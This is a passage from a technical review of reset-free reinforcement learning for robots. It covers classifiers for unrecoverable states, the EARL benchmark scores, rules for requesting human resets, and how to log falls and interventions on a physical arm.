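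In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), a language model does a binary search through such logs to find the decisive error. Asking for the first error can give a different answer, because an agent may recover from it. *AgentRx* (2026) describes a run in which a dataset of agent failures labels step 3 as the error because the agent couldn't open some documents, although it later got past that problem. Similarly, an arm might drop the mug in the middle of the table, pick it up again and push it over the edge ten minutes later. A person who searched for the first mistake would discard ten minutes of useful data.

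### Wrong labels and fewer labels

Binary search needs few labels, but a single mistake can give many states the wrong label. Suppose the mug falls at step 5,000, but the person marks step 12,500 as recoverable because the arm hides the floor from the camera. The search moves to the second half of the recording. Every further label there is 0, so the search puts the boundary just after step 12,500. The classifier then learns from 7,500 stuck states with the wrong label. If each label has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, all 15 are right in 46 per cent of trials, although mistakes close to the boundary do little harm.

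Xie and colleagues tested learning from unreliable labels in a simulated maze with trenches that the agent could enter but not leave. They gave some states the wrong label 20 per cent of the time, and replaced each label with a majority vote over neighbouring states. With ten neighbours, the agent succeeded 60 per cent of the time when trench states could be mislabelled as recoverable, and 80 per cent of the time when states beside the trenches could be mislabelled as unrecoverable. Voting over fewer neighbours led to less success. Using ten neighbours multiplies the labelling work by ten, and it wouldn't help with the hidden floor, because the arm would probably block the camera in all ten images.

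They also tried using fewer labels. When the program asked for a label only if the classifier's output was near 0.5, the maze needed fewer than 100 labels instead of about 3,000, with similar success. When it asked only if several classifiers disagreed, about 750 were enough. But neither method checks confident mistakes, so both are better suited to training an agent than to measuring how often it gets stuck.

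### Calling for help

A person provides labels only when they come to reset the scene. Until then, the agent relies on the classifier, a small neural network trained on all earlier labels. Its output, R̂(s), estimates the probability that state s is recoverable. When R̂(s) falls below 0.5, the agent requests a reset, and the person restores the scene and labels the latest recording.

The classifier also supplies provisional labels for the backup. On the tabletop task, Xie and colleagues compared using these labels with treating all unlabelled states as recoverable. After a million steps, both versions had requested about the same number of resets, but PAINT succeeded almost every time and the other version only about 60 per cent of the time.

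A theorem in the paper limits how much reward classifier errors can cost. If R̂ is never off by more than δ in any state, the loss is at most

2δ (R_max − R_min + ε) / (1 − γ)².

With rewards between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100 in total. The bound is therefore informative only if δ is below 0.0045, which few classifiers achieve in every state.

Before the person arrives, the agent takes random actions, for 300 steps in the two tasks with objects and for the rest of the episode in the maze. If the alarm was correct, these actions give the classifier more varied examples of unrecoverable states, and learning in the maze was slower without them. They also add to the steps spent stuck. After a false alarm they could do damage, since 300 random movements next to a mug near the edge may well push it off. The person would then find the mug on the floor and conclude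 that the alarm had been correct. A log should therefore record the scene both when the agent asked for help and when the person arrived.

Unlike the agent studied by Plaut and colleagues, PAINT asks for help only after entering an unrecoverable state, and sometimes it fails to ask. Xie and colleagues warn that if a new kind of unrecoverable state first appears late in training, the classifier may mistake it for a recoverable one. The labels that would correct this mistake arrive only with the next reset, which the agent won't request while it classifies the state as recoverable. The tabletop task had a scheduled reset every 200,000 steps, which limited such delays. During a delay, the count of requested resets stays low because the classifier has failed.

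### Results on four tasks

In the tabletop task, an arm moves a mug to one of four goals and loses the mug if it drops it outside a red boundary. For peg insertion, the researchers narrowed the table and removed its raised rim so the peg could fall off. In Half-Cheetah, a simulated running body must match a changing target speed and can flip onto its back. The estimates in the table below assume one binary search per trial of average length. Each search takes 9 labels in the maze, 15 in the tabletop and peg tasks, and 12 in Half-Cheetah.

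| Task | Resets with PAINT | Estimated labels | Reported labels | Labels if every step needs one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 400, all scheduled | 3,600 | 3,260 | 200,000 |
| Tabletop | 80 | 1,200 | 1,021 | – |
| Peg insertion | 124 | 1,860 | 2,083 | – |
| Half-Cheetah | About 750 | 9,000 | 8,748 | 3,000,000 |

The last column applies to SMBPO and SQRL, two safe reinforcement learning methods, which try to keep agents out of dangerous states. Xie and colleagues tested both methods in the maze but only SMBPO in Half-Cheetah. PAINT needed about 60 times fewer labels in the maze and over 300 times fewer in Half-Cheetah.

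The reset count leaves out most of the human work. If a label takes 5 seconds and putting the mug back takes 15, the 1,021 labels the agent requested while training on the tabletop task would take 85 minutes, and the 80 resets would take 20. The agent also received 1,000 examples of unrecoverable states before training began.

Leave No Trace needed more resets than PAINT partly because Xie and colleagues set it to request help after one failed reset attempt of 300 steps. A forward turn and a reset turn together took at most 600 steps, so three million steps contained at least 5,000 reset attempts. Even a reset policy that succeeded 98 per cent of the time would have led to about 100 requests, roughly as many as PAINT made in total. Eysenbach and colleagues had found that allowing more attempts greatly reduced manual resets.

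RAE, which learns from the order of states, also needed significantly more resets. It was designed as a penalty and had no rule for requesting help, so Xie and colleagues added one. They trained its network on pairs of states no more than about 10 steps apart. This short window makes transitions that take longer to undo look irreversible, so the agent will probably ask for help too often.

MEDAL is the most useful comparison for interpreting the count, because PAINT used MEDAL's reset policy on these two tasks. This policy learns to return the scene to states from demonstrations. MEDAL never requests a reset, so all 10 of its interventions were scheduled. Its count of requested resets was zero, the same as a perfect agent's, although it barely learned. If it lost the mug 25,000 steps after each reset on the tabletop task, it had nothing to move for seven eighths of its training.

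A variant of PAINT had a similar but milder problem. It asked for help when the estimated value of the state was low, instead of using the classifier. After a million steps on the tabletop task, it had requested about half as many resets, but its final performance was significantly worse.

Half-Cheetah offers the best check on PAINT's reset requests. A version of SMBPO that received the true label at every step and an immediate reset after every flip needed about as many resets as PAINT. This suggests that most of PAINT's 750 resets followed real flips rather than classifier errors. But a "flip" here means only that the body has turned past a certain angle. The researchers had made the cheetah's actions five times stronger, so it may sometimes have been able to roll back onto its feet, and the labels wouldn't show that.

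All of these experiments took place in simulation, where a program can supply the labels.

### A useful classifier with the wrong labels

In the maze, the trained classifier correctly marked the route to the goal as recoverable. It marked everywhere else as unrecoverable, including open areas that the agent could have walked out of. Xie and colleagues consider this an advantage because those areas are irrelevant to the task and the agent explores less by avoiding them.

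A classifier that labels harmless dead ends as unrecoverable will overcount irreversible transitions. Suppose the agent spends 500 of 10,000 steps in trenches and 1,500 in harmless dead ends. A log based on the classifier would show 2,000 steps stuck, four times the true number, and would list every wrong turn as an entry into an unrecoverable state. The success rate wouldn't reveal the error, because the error helps the policy. More training may not correct it either, since an agent that avoids the dead ends collects no new labels there. Anyone using such a classifier for measurement should test it on states from all of training, including early exploration.

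### Requesting resets without labels

Zhang and Weihs argue that labels can also treat too many states as recoverable. A peg at the far edge of a table is recoverable by definition, but if the current policy can't pick it up, the robot has stopped learning. A state is near-irreversible for a policy π if the probability that π reaches a goal from it within N steps is less than ε. The same peg position may therefore be near-irreversible with a limit of 300 steps but not with a limit of 3,000.

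Their program can't calculate this probability, so it uses the variety of recent states instead. In most of their experiments, two consecutive blocks of 300 steps with low variety triggered a request. They measured variety in four ways, including the standard deviation and entropy of the states, and all four worked about equally well. They also replaced the forward and reset policies with a single policy that gets a new random goal every 300 steps, while the objects stay where they are.

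In the general approach, called reset-minimizing reinforcement learning, the agent may ask for a reset at any time but should do so as rarely as possible. Researchers compare methods by their success rates at equal numbers of resets.

Their peg experiments show how much counting unrecoverable states can miss. They trained an arm until it succeeded nearly every time, then let it continue with very few scheduled resets. Whenever the peg fell off the table, the simulator put it back at once, so the arm spent no time in a state that a person would label unrecoverable. Its success rate still fell steadily until the next scheduled reset, then jumped back to nearly 100 per cent. The failures clustered near the edge of the table. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern with large pretrained models, whose success peaked right after each reset and then declined.

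Zhang and Weihs also reran PAINT. It reached about 60 per cent success with around 120 resets on the narrow table, but did much worse on a table of normal width. When they ran the same partly trained policy on both, the peg always fell off the narrow table, but on the wide one it mostly came to rest near the edge, where the arm couldn't pick it up. Each fall counts as an entry into an unrecoverable state and gets a label of 0. A peg stuck near the edge does neither, so the agent doesn't ask for help, although it is just as stuck. Widening the table would therefore lower the count of entries while making the robot learn less.

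The opposite happened in a navigation task, where a simulated robot searches homes for objects such as a television. Nothing in these homes can break or fall, so there are no unrecoverable states. The program still used 635 resets over 100 million steps, most of them in the first half of training. After training, the robot succeeded in 55 per cent of tests in unfamiliar homes, compared with 50 per cent for ordinary training with 2 million resets and 34 per cent with no resets after the initial set-up. The resets were worthwhile, but none of them corresponded to an irreversible event.

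### Asking when help is useful

A robot can also decide whether to ask for help by predicting how much the help would achieve. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained such a rule on 134 simulated runs of a robot exploring tunnels. They compared it with a simpler rule in sessions with 20 volunteers and a real four-legged robot. The simpler rule raised an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. Each volunteer could set waypoints to guide the robot and had to check the objects it detected.

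The learned rule produced 10.7 alerts per ten-minute session, compared with 17.0 for the simpler rule, and the robot explored 678 square metres instead of 596. About 63 per cent of the learned rule's alerts led to an intervention followed by progress, compared with 47 per cent for the simpler rule. That is roughly seven useful alerts per session instead of eight, so most of the alerts it avoided would not have led to progress.

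Under this rule, the robot doesn't send an alert when it predicts that help won't work, even if it is stuck. The drop in alerts from 17.0 to 10.7 therefore doesn't show that the robot got stuck less often. To measure the benefit of help directly, the researchers replayed 40 simulated situations with and without it. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help.

A fixed threshold can also fail when the help is brief. In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025), an agent asked a helper to take over individual steps whenever its estimated chance of success was too low. In one example, the agent was in a difficult region where each step of help brought it just above the threshold, and it soon dropped below again. It did worse than an agent that received help at random times. A full reset avoids this problem, but putting a fallen mug back just inside the edge of the table could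 easily recreate it.

### Labels from branched continuations

When a program can save and restore states, researchers can test whether an agent could have recovered instead of asking a person to judge. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed*, did this with a language model that was learning to solve competition mathematics problems from a larger model, its teacher. After the smaller model made an error, the teacher made two kinds of attempt with the same remaining budget. In one it continued from the error, and in the other the program first rolled the error back. If p_cont and p_roll are the two success rates, the label is

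- recoverable if p_cont is at least 0.5;
- irreversible but avoidable if p_cont is at most 0.25 and p_roll is at least 0.5;
- ambiguous otherwise.

Of 200 errors, 65 were recoverable, 34 were irreversible but avoidable, and 101 were ambiguous. Continuing beat rolling back by an average of 0.185 in the recoverable group and lost to it by 1.000 in the irreversible group. The definition of the irreversible group guarantees a loss of at least 0.25, so only the size of the difference is informative. The averages also suggest that each label was based on very little evidence, because one attempt of each kind per state would produce exactly these numbers. An average of −1.000 means that continuing always failed and rolling back always succeeded, and 0.185 is 12 divided by 65. With a single attempt, an error that the teacher could fix 30 per cent of the time would be labelled recoverable three times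 in ten.

The labels seemed useful for training. The smaller model solved 58 per cent of 30 new problems when its training used the labels to choose which errors to keep and which to roll back, compared with 52 per cent for the best alternative. But training with the labels used about three times as much of the teacher's output.

Unlike PAINT's labels, the second label also identifies the action that caused the failure. If the arm can finish the task from just before a push but not from just after it, the push caused the failure. If it fails from both points, the mistake may have come earlier. However, success rates can rise and fall along a run, so there may be no single boundary for a binary search to find.

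On a real table, someone would have to recreate the scene before every attempt. With four attempts of each kind, testing 200 states would take 1,600 placements of the mug, twenty times as many as the resets PAINT needed for the whole tabletop task. The same test is easy to run in a simulator, and it could show how often a classifier's labels are wrong before anyone relies on them for a count.

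## Choosing a benchmark and a reset schedule

A simulator can give several methods the same task and the same amount of help, which makes their results comparable. The standard benchmark for reset-free learning is EARL (Environments for Autonomous Reinforcement Learning), a set of six simulated robot tasks that Sharma and colleagues published with their framework in 2021. EARL tests whether a robot can learn when help is rare, but not how careful it is while learning. Measuring that requires changing both the tasks and the reset rules.

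### Six tasks and their timetables

| Task | What the robot has to do | Steps between resets | Steps in one test | Demonstrations (doing + undoing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Move a mug to one of four coasters | 200,000 | 200 | 12 + 12 |
| Door | Close an open door | 200,000 | 300 | 5 + 5 |
| Peg | Pick up a peg and insert it | 100,000 | 200 | 10 + 10 |
| Kitchen | Operate a microwave, burner and cabinets | 100,000 | 400 | None |
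| Light bulb | Pick up a bulb with a four-fingered hand | 400,000 | 400 | None |
| Minitaur | Walk to goals inside a pen | 100,000 | 1,000 | None |

In the first three tasks, the reward is 1 when the object is in the right place and 0 otherwise. An untrained arm would almost never receive a reward, so EARL supplies a few demonstrations. In the other three, the reward changes gradually, for example with the distance to the goal. Sharma and colleagues' loading code on the benchmark's website lists only five of the six tasks, omitting the light bulb.

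At 20 steps a second, the intervals between resets last from 83 minutes to five and a half hours. Ordinary training resets the scene after every attempt, so EARL allows a thousandth as many resets on the tabletop task and a hundredth as many on Minitaur.

### Deployed and continuing evaluation

EARL scores each method in two ways. The first, deployed evaluation, measures how far the learned policy falls short of the best one from a fresh start, summed over training. Intervention-efficiency adapts this sum, D. In practice, researchers pause every 10,000 steps, run the current policy ten times from fresh starts without giving the learner any data from these runs, and plot the average.

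Continuing evaluation measures the average reward the robot actually collects during training:

C = lim_{h→∞} (1/h) E[ r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_h, a_h) ].

It suits a robot that has to do its job while it learns, such as one that keeps a house clean.

Training reward and deployed performance can rank agents in opposite orders. On the door task, an agent with only a forward policy scored 0.00 in its final deployed tests, while an agent with forward and reset policies scored 1.00. But the forward-only agent earned more reward in training, 0.373 per step compared with 0.329. An agent can keep earning reward by leaving the door shut, whereas the agent with a reset policy kept opening it to practise.

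Neither deployed evaluation nor continuing evaluation measures irreversible events separately. If a mug falls off the table during training, the fall doesn't directly affect the deployed evaluation score, because every test begins with the mug back on the table. The fall does lower the average reward in continuing evaluation, because the reward stops, but slow learning lowers it too.

Deployed evaluation also needs many resets. On the tabletop task, a training interval of 200,000 steps contains 20 test sessions of ten runs each, so the tests use 200 resets for every one in training. A simulator does them instantly, but on a real table, someone following the same protocol would spend nearly all their time setting up tests.

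### What goes wrong when resets are rare

To find out how much ordinary methods depend on resets, Sharma and colleagues trained SAC on two simpler simulated tasks with resets from 1,000 to 200,000 steps apart. In one, a cheetah runs as fast as it can along an endless plane, and in the other, a fish swims to a target. SAC did worse on both tasks as resets became rarer.

The cheetah's decline is surprising, because a runner on an endless plane never needs to go back. Sharma and colleagues attribute it to errors in the Q-values. Each Q-value's target relies on the estimate for the next state, so errors can build up over a very long run. At every 1,000th step, they left out the next state's value and used only the reward as the target. This almost solved the problem for the cheetah.

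Even with the fix, the fish performed worse as the interval between resets grew. After reaching its target, the fish has to swim away before it can practise reaching it again, and its reward doesn't encourage that. The fix corrects the learning calculations but doesn't provide the missing practice, which is what a reset policy is for.

Patil and colleagues found that agents do much better if they keep the next state's value when they switch policies, which may seem to contradict the fix. The difference may lie in how often the agent drops that value. With γ = 0.99, dropping it once every 1,000 steps is on average like lowering γ to 0.989, which reduces the value of a steady reward by 9 per cent. Dropping it every 100 steps is like lowering γ to 0.98, which halves the value of that reward.

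The way the state is described can also make agents depend on resets. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* compared training without resets to training with random resets, at probabilities of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 per step. On Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot, SAC improved on random behaviour about 15 times as much with the best of the three reset rates as it did without resets. On Pusher, resets made almost no difference.

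The swimmer's joint angles had no upper or lower limit. In one run without resets, an angle drifted to −50 radians, about eight full turns, so the agent kept receiving values it had never seen even though its body was in a familiar position. When the researchers wrapped the angles into a single turn, SAC's improvement without resets became about 11 times as large, so much of the benefit of resets in Swimmer had come from keeping the angles small.

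### The scores

Four methods that learn some form of reset have scores on the first three tasks. Forward-backward learning alternates between attempting the task and returning to the start. R3L uses a reset policy that looks for unfamiliar states, so each attempt begins somewhere new.

*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) introduced VaPRL, which chooses the starting point of each attempt according to the agent's skill. It considers the states from which the agent's estimated value of reaching the goal is above a threshold, and picks the one closest to the normal start. The mug arm would begin practising a few centimetres from the coaster and gradually move further back.

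*A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Ahmad and Finn, 2022) introduces MEDAL. MEDAL trains a classifier to distinguish demonstration states from states the reset policy reaches, and rewards the reset policy for reaching states that the classifier classifies as demonstration states. Attempts at the task can therefore begin anywhere along the demonstrated route.

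The table also includes an agent with only a forward policy and an "oracle" trained the ordinary way, with a reset after every attempt. All scores are averages of five runs, and the maximum is 1.

| Method | Tabletop | Door | Peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward policy only | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Forward-backward | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| R3L | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| VaPRL | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| MEDAL | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
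| Oracle | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Peg insertion shows the largest gap. The MEDAL paper points out that a robot working alone can push the peg into places where it is hard to retrieve, while the oracle gets the peg back every 200 steps. MEDAL's 0.40 was the first real progress, but with a standard error of 0.16 over only five runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0 to 0.84.

On the tabletop task, the methods with learned resets scored higher than the oracle. The oracle's gap to VaPRL is only about 1.6 standard errors, using the oracle's standard error of 0.11. A plausible reason for the gap is that the oracle always starts from the same state, whereas the other methods practise from many. In a separate experiment with ordinary resets, the MEDAL researchers started episodes from states that a good policy would visit, and final performance rose by nearly 18 per cent. An oracle with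 frequent resets is therefore a useful reference but not an upper limit.

Training from varied states also seems to make policies more robust. Sharma and colleagues started the final tabletop policies from random positions instead of the usual one. VaPRL's performance dropped by 2 per cent, forward-backward learning's by 14.3 per cent and the oracle's by 37.4 per cent. Ordinary deployed tests don't measure this difference because they start from the same position the oracle always started from in training. A policy that copes with unfamiliar positions would presumably also need fewer rescues in deployment.

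The oracle was well ahead on the other three tasks. On the kitchen task it scored 1,204, while every reset-free method scored below −2,600. On the light bulb task it scored 2,029, and the best reset-free method, R3L, scored 729. The EARL paper states that R3L beat the oracle on Minitaur, but its table lists −186 for R3L and −42 for the oracle.

### A reset count that is only a setting

The VaPRL paper reports that its method needed 1,000 times fewer resets than the oracle on the tabletop task and 500 times fewer on the door. These figures are ratios of the reset intervals set for each method. VaPRL had a reset every 200,000 steps on both tasks, while the oracle had one every 200 steps on the tabletop task and every 400 on the door. The forward-only agent also had 1,000 times fewer resets than the oracle on the tabletop task, but it mostly failed. VaPRL's success rate is the evidence that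 it learned well with so few resets.

All resets on EARL are scheduled, so every method gets the same number on a given task. A tabletop run of 3,000,000 steps has 14 resets after the initial set-up. The standard protocol doesn't record irreversible transitions.

Most of these tasks offer few chances to make an irreversible transition. Patil and colleagues note that the four EARL tasks they used (tabletop, door, peg and Minitaur) contain no irreversible states. The VaPRL paper limits its method to reversible environments and suggests adding walls where an object could get out of reach. *An Empirical Study* gave a simulated four-legged "ant" robot a wider range of leg movement so that it could get up after flipping over.

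Such changes can give the agent help that nobody counts. In two tasks from IBC, an earlier method, an invisible limit keeps a block on the table, and the block can bounce back when it reaches the limit. *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2024) replaced the limit with solid walls in harder versions of both tasks. The block then came to rest in corners, and the robot had to drag it out. IBC learned the original tasks but failed on the harder ones, even with two million training steps. The harder versions also had a larger workspace and a movable gripper, so the walls may not be the only cause of the failure.

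The forward-backward scores don't measure the effect of early aborts, in which an agent stops before a dangerous push. Sharma and colleagues cite Leave No Trace as a source for this baseline, but they describe the baseline as alternating between two rewards for a fixed number of steps. Early aborts also can't help much on tasks where no push is dangerous.

### Altering the benchmark to measure caution

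To measure caution, the benchmark must allow the robot to push objects out of its own reach. On the tabletop task, this means removing whatever keeps the mug within reach, much as Xie and colleagues did for PAINT. The simulator tracks the mug's exact position, so a short script can log the step at which the mug goes out of reach. The script should only write to the log, because resetting the scene or signaling the fall to the agent would do part of the agent's task for it.

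The agent then needs an action for requesting a reset. Scheduled resets should remain as a fallback for agents that never request one. The log should list scheduled resets, requests and entries into unrecoverable states separately, with the step number of each.

Suppose two arms train on this version for 3,000,000 steps. Each has 14 scheduled resets and requests 6 more, so both reset counts are 20. But the script logs 5 falls for the first arm and 18 for the second. The first arm's requests could have covered all its falls. The second arm's requests could have covered at most 6, so at least 12 falls lasted until the next scheduled reset or the end of the run. If those 12 lasted 100,000 steps on average, which is half the interval between scheduled resets, the arm spent 1,200,000 steps, or 40 per cent of its training, without a mug. Its final success rate could still be as high as the first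 arm's if it learned enough in the remaining time.

The script should also run during the tests. A test scores 0 whether the mug stops short of the coaster or lands on the floor, but only the fall would require a person to intervene.

### Where the scores stand

The gap to the oracle has narrowed considerably on EARL's original tasks. In 2024, Patil and colleagues' method, RISC, matched or beat the oracle on both the door and peg tasks. They describe the tabletop and door tasks as close to saturated, meaning scores are too near the maximum to separate good methods. On Minitaur, RISC did not improve on the best earlier result.

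In the same year, Yang and colleagues took a different approach with MoReFree, an agent that learns a model to predict the results of its actions and trains its policy largely on predicted runs. In about a fifth of its practice cycles, it tries to reach a task goal and then a starting state. In the rest, it explores. Without demonstrations or a reward from the environment, MoReFree and a simpler version of it beat earlier reset-free methods on seven of eight tasks, including EARL's tabletop task. The tabletop run ended before the first scheduled reset, so the only reset was the initial set-up.

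Both versions failed on the eighth task, EARL's door, which forward-backward learning had already solved. Yang and colleagues then tested the underlying algorithm, Dreamer, with ordinary resets. It still couldn't solve the door reliably after a million steps, while SAC needed 200,000. The failure therefore probably has little to do with resets. Comparing only with an SAC oracle would not have shown this, because the agents differed in both resets and learning algorithm.

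These 2024 results appear to be the latest scores on EARL's own tasks. A 2025 Stanford lecture, *RL for Robots*, still presents EARL results with a reset every 200,000 steps. But new methods increasingly report results from real robots, with different tasks and rules for help. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), for example, uses vision-language models to run the practice loop.

Some of this work reports human help as an outcome. In *Recova* (2026), a robot learned to draw a mahjong tile over four rounds of data collection. A person took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and none of seven in the last. With only seven episodes, the true rate in the last round could still be as high as 35 per cent. Counting takeovers also differs from counting lost objects, because a person may take over long before anything becomes unrecoverable.

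### A procedure

1. Choose at least one task in which the robot can lose something and one in which it can't. In the second, every request for a reset is either a false alarm or a sign that the current policy is stuck in a state that a better one could leave. The altered tabletop task is suitable for measuring falls even though the original no longer separates methods by success.

2. Check the state description before blaming poor results on missing resets. Look for values that drift during a long run, as the swimmer's angles did, and wrap or limit them.

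3. Set the reset interval by how often a person could come. At 20 steps a second, a visit every two hours means an interval of 144,000 steps. Then repeat the comparison at about a third and three times that interval, since one setting may favour one method. Zhou (2026), in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, found that resets at fixed intervals could speed up learning more than randomly timed ones, but only over a narrower range of rates.

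4. Give every method the same learning algorithm, demonstrations and rules for help. The baselines should include an oracle with frequent resets, a forward-only agent, and a forward-backward agent both with and without early aborts. Add a simple rule for requesting help, such as asking after two failures. Telrandhe and Sharma included such a rule in their plan and undertook in advance to report the result if it did as well as their more elaborate method.

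5. Use more than the usual five runs. If a method succeeds in five runs out of five, it could still fail in up to 45 per cent of runs, at 95 per cent confidence. With 20 out of 20, the limit is 14 per cent. Falls need large totals as well: if they were independent, 10 falls against 20 would be a difference of 1.8 standard errors, and 40 against 80 a difference of 3.7. Falls within one run often share a cause, so compare totals per run instead of pooling all the falls.

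6. Count the help used for tuning. Patil and colleagues searched over three settings with 3, 4 and 4 possible values, which makes 48 combinations. On a real robot, trying them all would take far more resets than the final experiment, and the arm would drop mugs in those runs too.

7. Fix the test schedule before training starts, and log test resets separately from training resets. If the same method will later run on hardware, hold the tests at the scheduled resets, when a person is at the table anyway.

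## Keeping the count on a physical robot

On a real table, no script can read the mug's exact position. A program has to infer a fall from camera images, or a person has to notice it, and any mistakes they make affect the count.

### Detecting success and loss

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that Leave No Trace relies on the true reward and a perfect test of whether a reset has worked, and a robot with only a camera has neither. They measured part of the effect of lacking this information in simulation, where a three-fingered hand had to move an object to a target position. With the object's exact position and the true reward, the agent needed about 200,000 samples with resets and 500,000 without. Learning from images, it needed about 800,000 with resets and didn't succeed without them. A reset count from a simulator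 that supplies exact positions may therefore be too low for a robot that has to use a camera.

Even one cube and one tray can be hard to monitor. Telrandhe and Sharma wrote a program that finds the cube in the image from a fixed camera and reports it as on the table, in the tray or outside both. It needed three corrections:

- Because of perspective, the centre of a cube lying in the tray appeared outside the tray's outline. The program now uses the point where the cube touches the surface.
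- A cube in mid-air could look as if it was in the tray. A success now requires the cube to stay within 6 pixels for 15 frames.
- The arm hid the tray at the moment of release. A placement now also counts if the gripper opens while the arm is turned to an angle typical of the demonstrations and the cube has left the table.

The program requests help whenever the cube is outside both regions, without measuring whether the arm can reach it. A better policy might be able to retrieve the cube from some of those places, so the number of requests is not a count of unrecoverable states.

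False alarms are also easier to notice than missed falls. If the program reports the mug missing while it is still on the table, the person who answers the call will see the mistake. A missed fall triggers no call, so nobody will know about it until someone next looks. To catch missed falls, someone has to review video of a sample of the attempts that triggered no call.

A program can log its own requests for help, but it has no record of when someone reaches in without being asked. In one of Telrandhe and Sharma's sessions, two attempts began while a hand was still moving the cube. They excluded both by ruling out attempts shorter than 2 seconds, a limit they chose after seeing the data. A button for the person to press before and after helping would avoid the problem.

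Researchers also have to decide which human help to count. *Find Something You Can't Do* counts an intervention only if the robot could not have continued without it, and a person verifies each one. That rule excludes help such as straightening a mug because it looks untidy, even though the robot still benefits.

### Early unattended runs

Zhu and colleagues also trained a real three-fingered hand, with a camera as its only sensor. A person supplied images of the finished task, a classifier trained on those images provided the reward, and the researchers left the robot unattended. It learned to turn a valve after 17 hours and to move beads along an abacus row after 5. Unattended training was easier because the hand couldn't drop a valve or a bead. The researchers tried the task with a loose object only in simulation. They tested all the saved policies after training, so setting up the tests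 didn't interrupt it.

In *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning*, Gupta, Yu and colleagues (2021) trained a four-fingered hand on an arm to pick up a three-pronged object, flip it into its palm and turn it to a target angle. The robot learned a separate policy for each stage, plus one for sliding the object back to the middle of the table. When it dropped the object, it practised sliding and picking up, which also prepared the next attempt at turning. After about 60 hours of training, the hand succeeded at turning the object about 70 per cent of the time. A second task, inserting a pipe, took about 25 hours of training and reached a success rate of more than 60 per cent.

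The researchers report that nobody intervened in either run once the objects were in place and the robot was on. But they had written the rules for choosing the next stage by hand, and a script positioned the arm during pick-ups. In the first task, a motion-capture system tracked the object. The manual reset count of zero does not include drops, since every drop became a starting point for more practice.

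A walking robot commonly needs a person's help when it falls over or walks out of the training area. *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020) addressed both problems. The system alternated between walking directions to keep the robot inside the area and learned under a safety constraint that reduced falls. A hand-designed controller stood the robot up after a fall. The system needed fewer than a tenth as many manual resets as an earlier one. Preventing falls and recovering from them automatically both reduce manual resets, but only prevention avoids the impact, so the log needs a separate count of falls.

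*Self-Improving Robots* (2023) extended MEDAL to MEDAL++, which also infers its reward from a small set of demonstrations. A real robot practised doing and undoing each task, and its success rate was 30 to 70 per cent higher than with imitation of the demonstrations alone. That figure does not measure how much help the robot needed during practice.

### A cost for every attempt

Telrandhe and Sharma logged both successful and failed attempts, whether or not a person had to help. Their robot is a self-built SO-101, a small arm with six servos and 3D-printed parts. One policy, "place", moves a cube from a taped square on the table to the tray, and another, "retrieve", brings it back. They trained "place" on 43 demonstrations and "retrieve" on 76, then froze both policies. The experiment therefore measures how much human help a robot needs when it practices without learning. A robot starting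 from scratch would presumably fail more often at first.

For attempt n, the log records a cost with three parts, c_n = (t_n, d_n, h_n). Here t_n is the time in seconds, h_n is the number of interventions, and d_n is the total movement of all the joints:

d_n = Σ_τ Σ_j | q_{τ,j} − q_{τ−1,j} |,

where q_{τ,j} is the angle of joint j at step τ. Joint travel stands in for wear on the servos, although the researchers have not yet compared it with the servos' current or temperature. Each row also gives the task, the cube's starting region, the outcome and the number of steps.

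The log is meant to help the robot choose what to do next. The proposed rule maximises the expected sum of G_n − λ·c_n, where G_n is the improvement from attempt n, c_n records the attempt's seconds, degrees of joint movement and interventions, and λ sets the weight of each. While the policies are frozen, G_n is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

In a first ten-minute session, the arm made 11 attempts, succeeded in 6 and needed a person once. Failed attempts took up 242 of the 434 seconds (56 per cent) in which a policy was moving the arm. Near the end, under the retrieve policy, the arm twice hovered a centimetre or two above the cube without grasping it. The program would have kept retrying, at 48 seconds per attempt, while the intervention count stayed at one.

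Running the policies in sequence also required a reset the researchers hadn't planned. The place policy worked on its own but failed all five attempts in the loop, because each attempt began wherever the arm had last stopped. The researchers then made the arm return to a fixed pose after every attempt, which takes about 5 seconds. These returns and the detector's checks later took up about a quarter of all robot time.

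### Two rules for asking for help

The main comparison took place on 12 and 13 October 2026. Under the first rule, the arm continued as long as the cube was in one of the two regions and requested help otherwise. The second rule added a request after two failures in a row, similar to the N-attempt rule in Leave No Trace. The robot-time clock stopped whenever a person was helping.

| Measure | Continue when possible | Also ask after two failures |
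|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 3 | 2 |
| Robot time | 30.9 minutes | 20.1 minutes |
| Successful attempts | 37 of 47 (78.7%) | 21 of 32 (65.6%) |
| Robot time per success | 50 seconds | 57 seconds |
| Joint travel per success | 7,690° | 8,326° |
| Interventions | 5 | 6 |
| Interventions per success | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Human time per success | 2.3 seconds | 10.4 seconds |

The second rule did worse on every measure. Asking for help after repeated failures makes sense if one failure makes the next more likely, but Telrandhe and Sharma found no sign of this. The place policy succeeded in 8 of 13 attempts that directly followed a failed placement (62 per cent), compared with 28 of 47 overall (60 per cent). If failures are independent, many of the rule's requests will be made when the robot has been unlucky rather than stuck.

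The researchers also split the human time by cause. Of the second rule's 10.4 seconds per success, people spent 2.5 setting up the cube at the start of a session and 7.1 dealing with cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach. The rule itself added only 0.8 seconds, from two of its three requests. The third request is not included in that figure because the cube needed a person then anyway.

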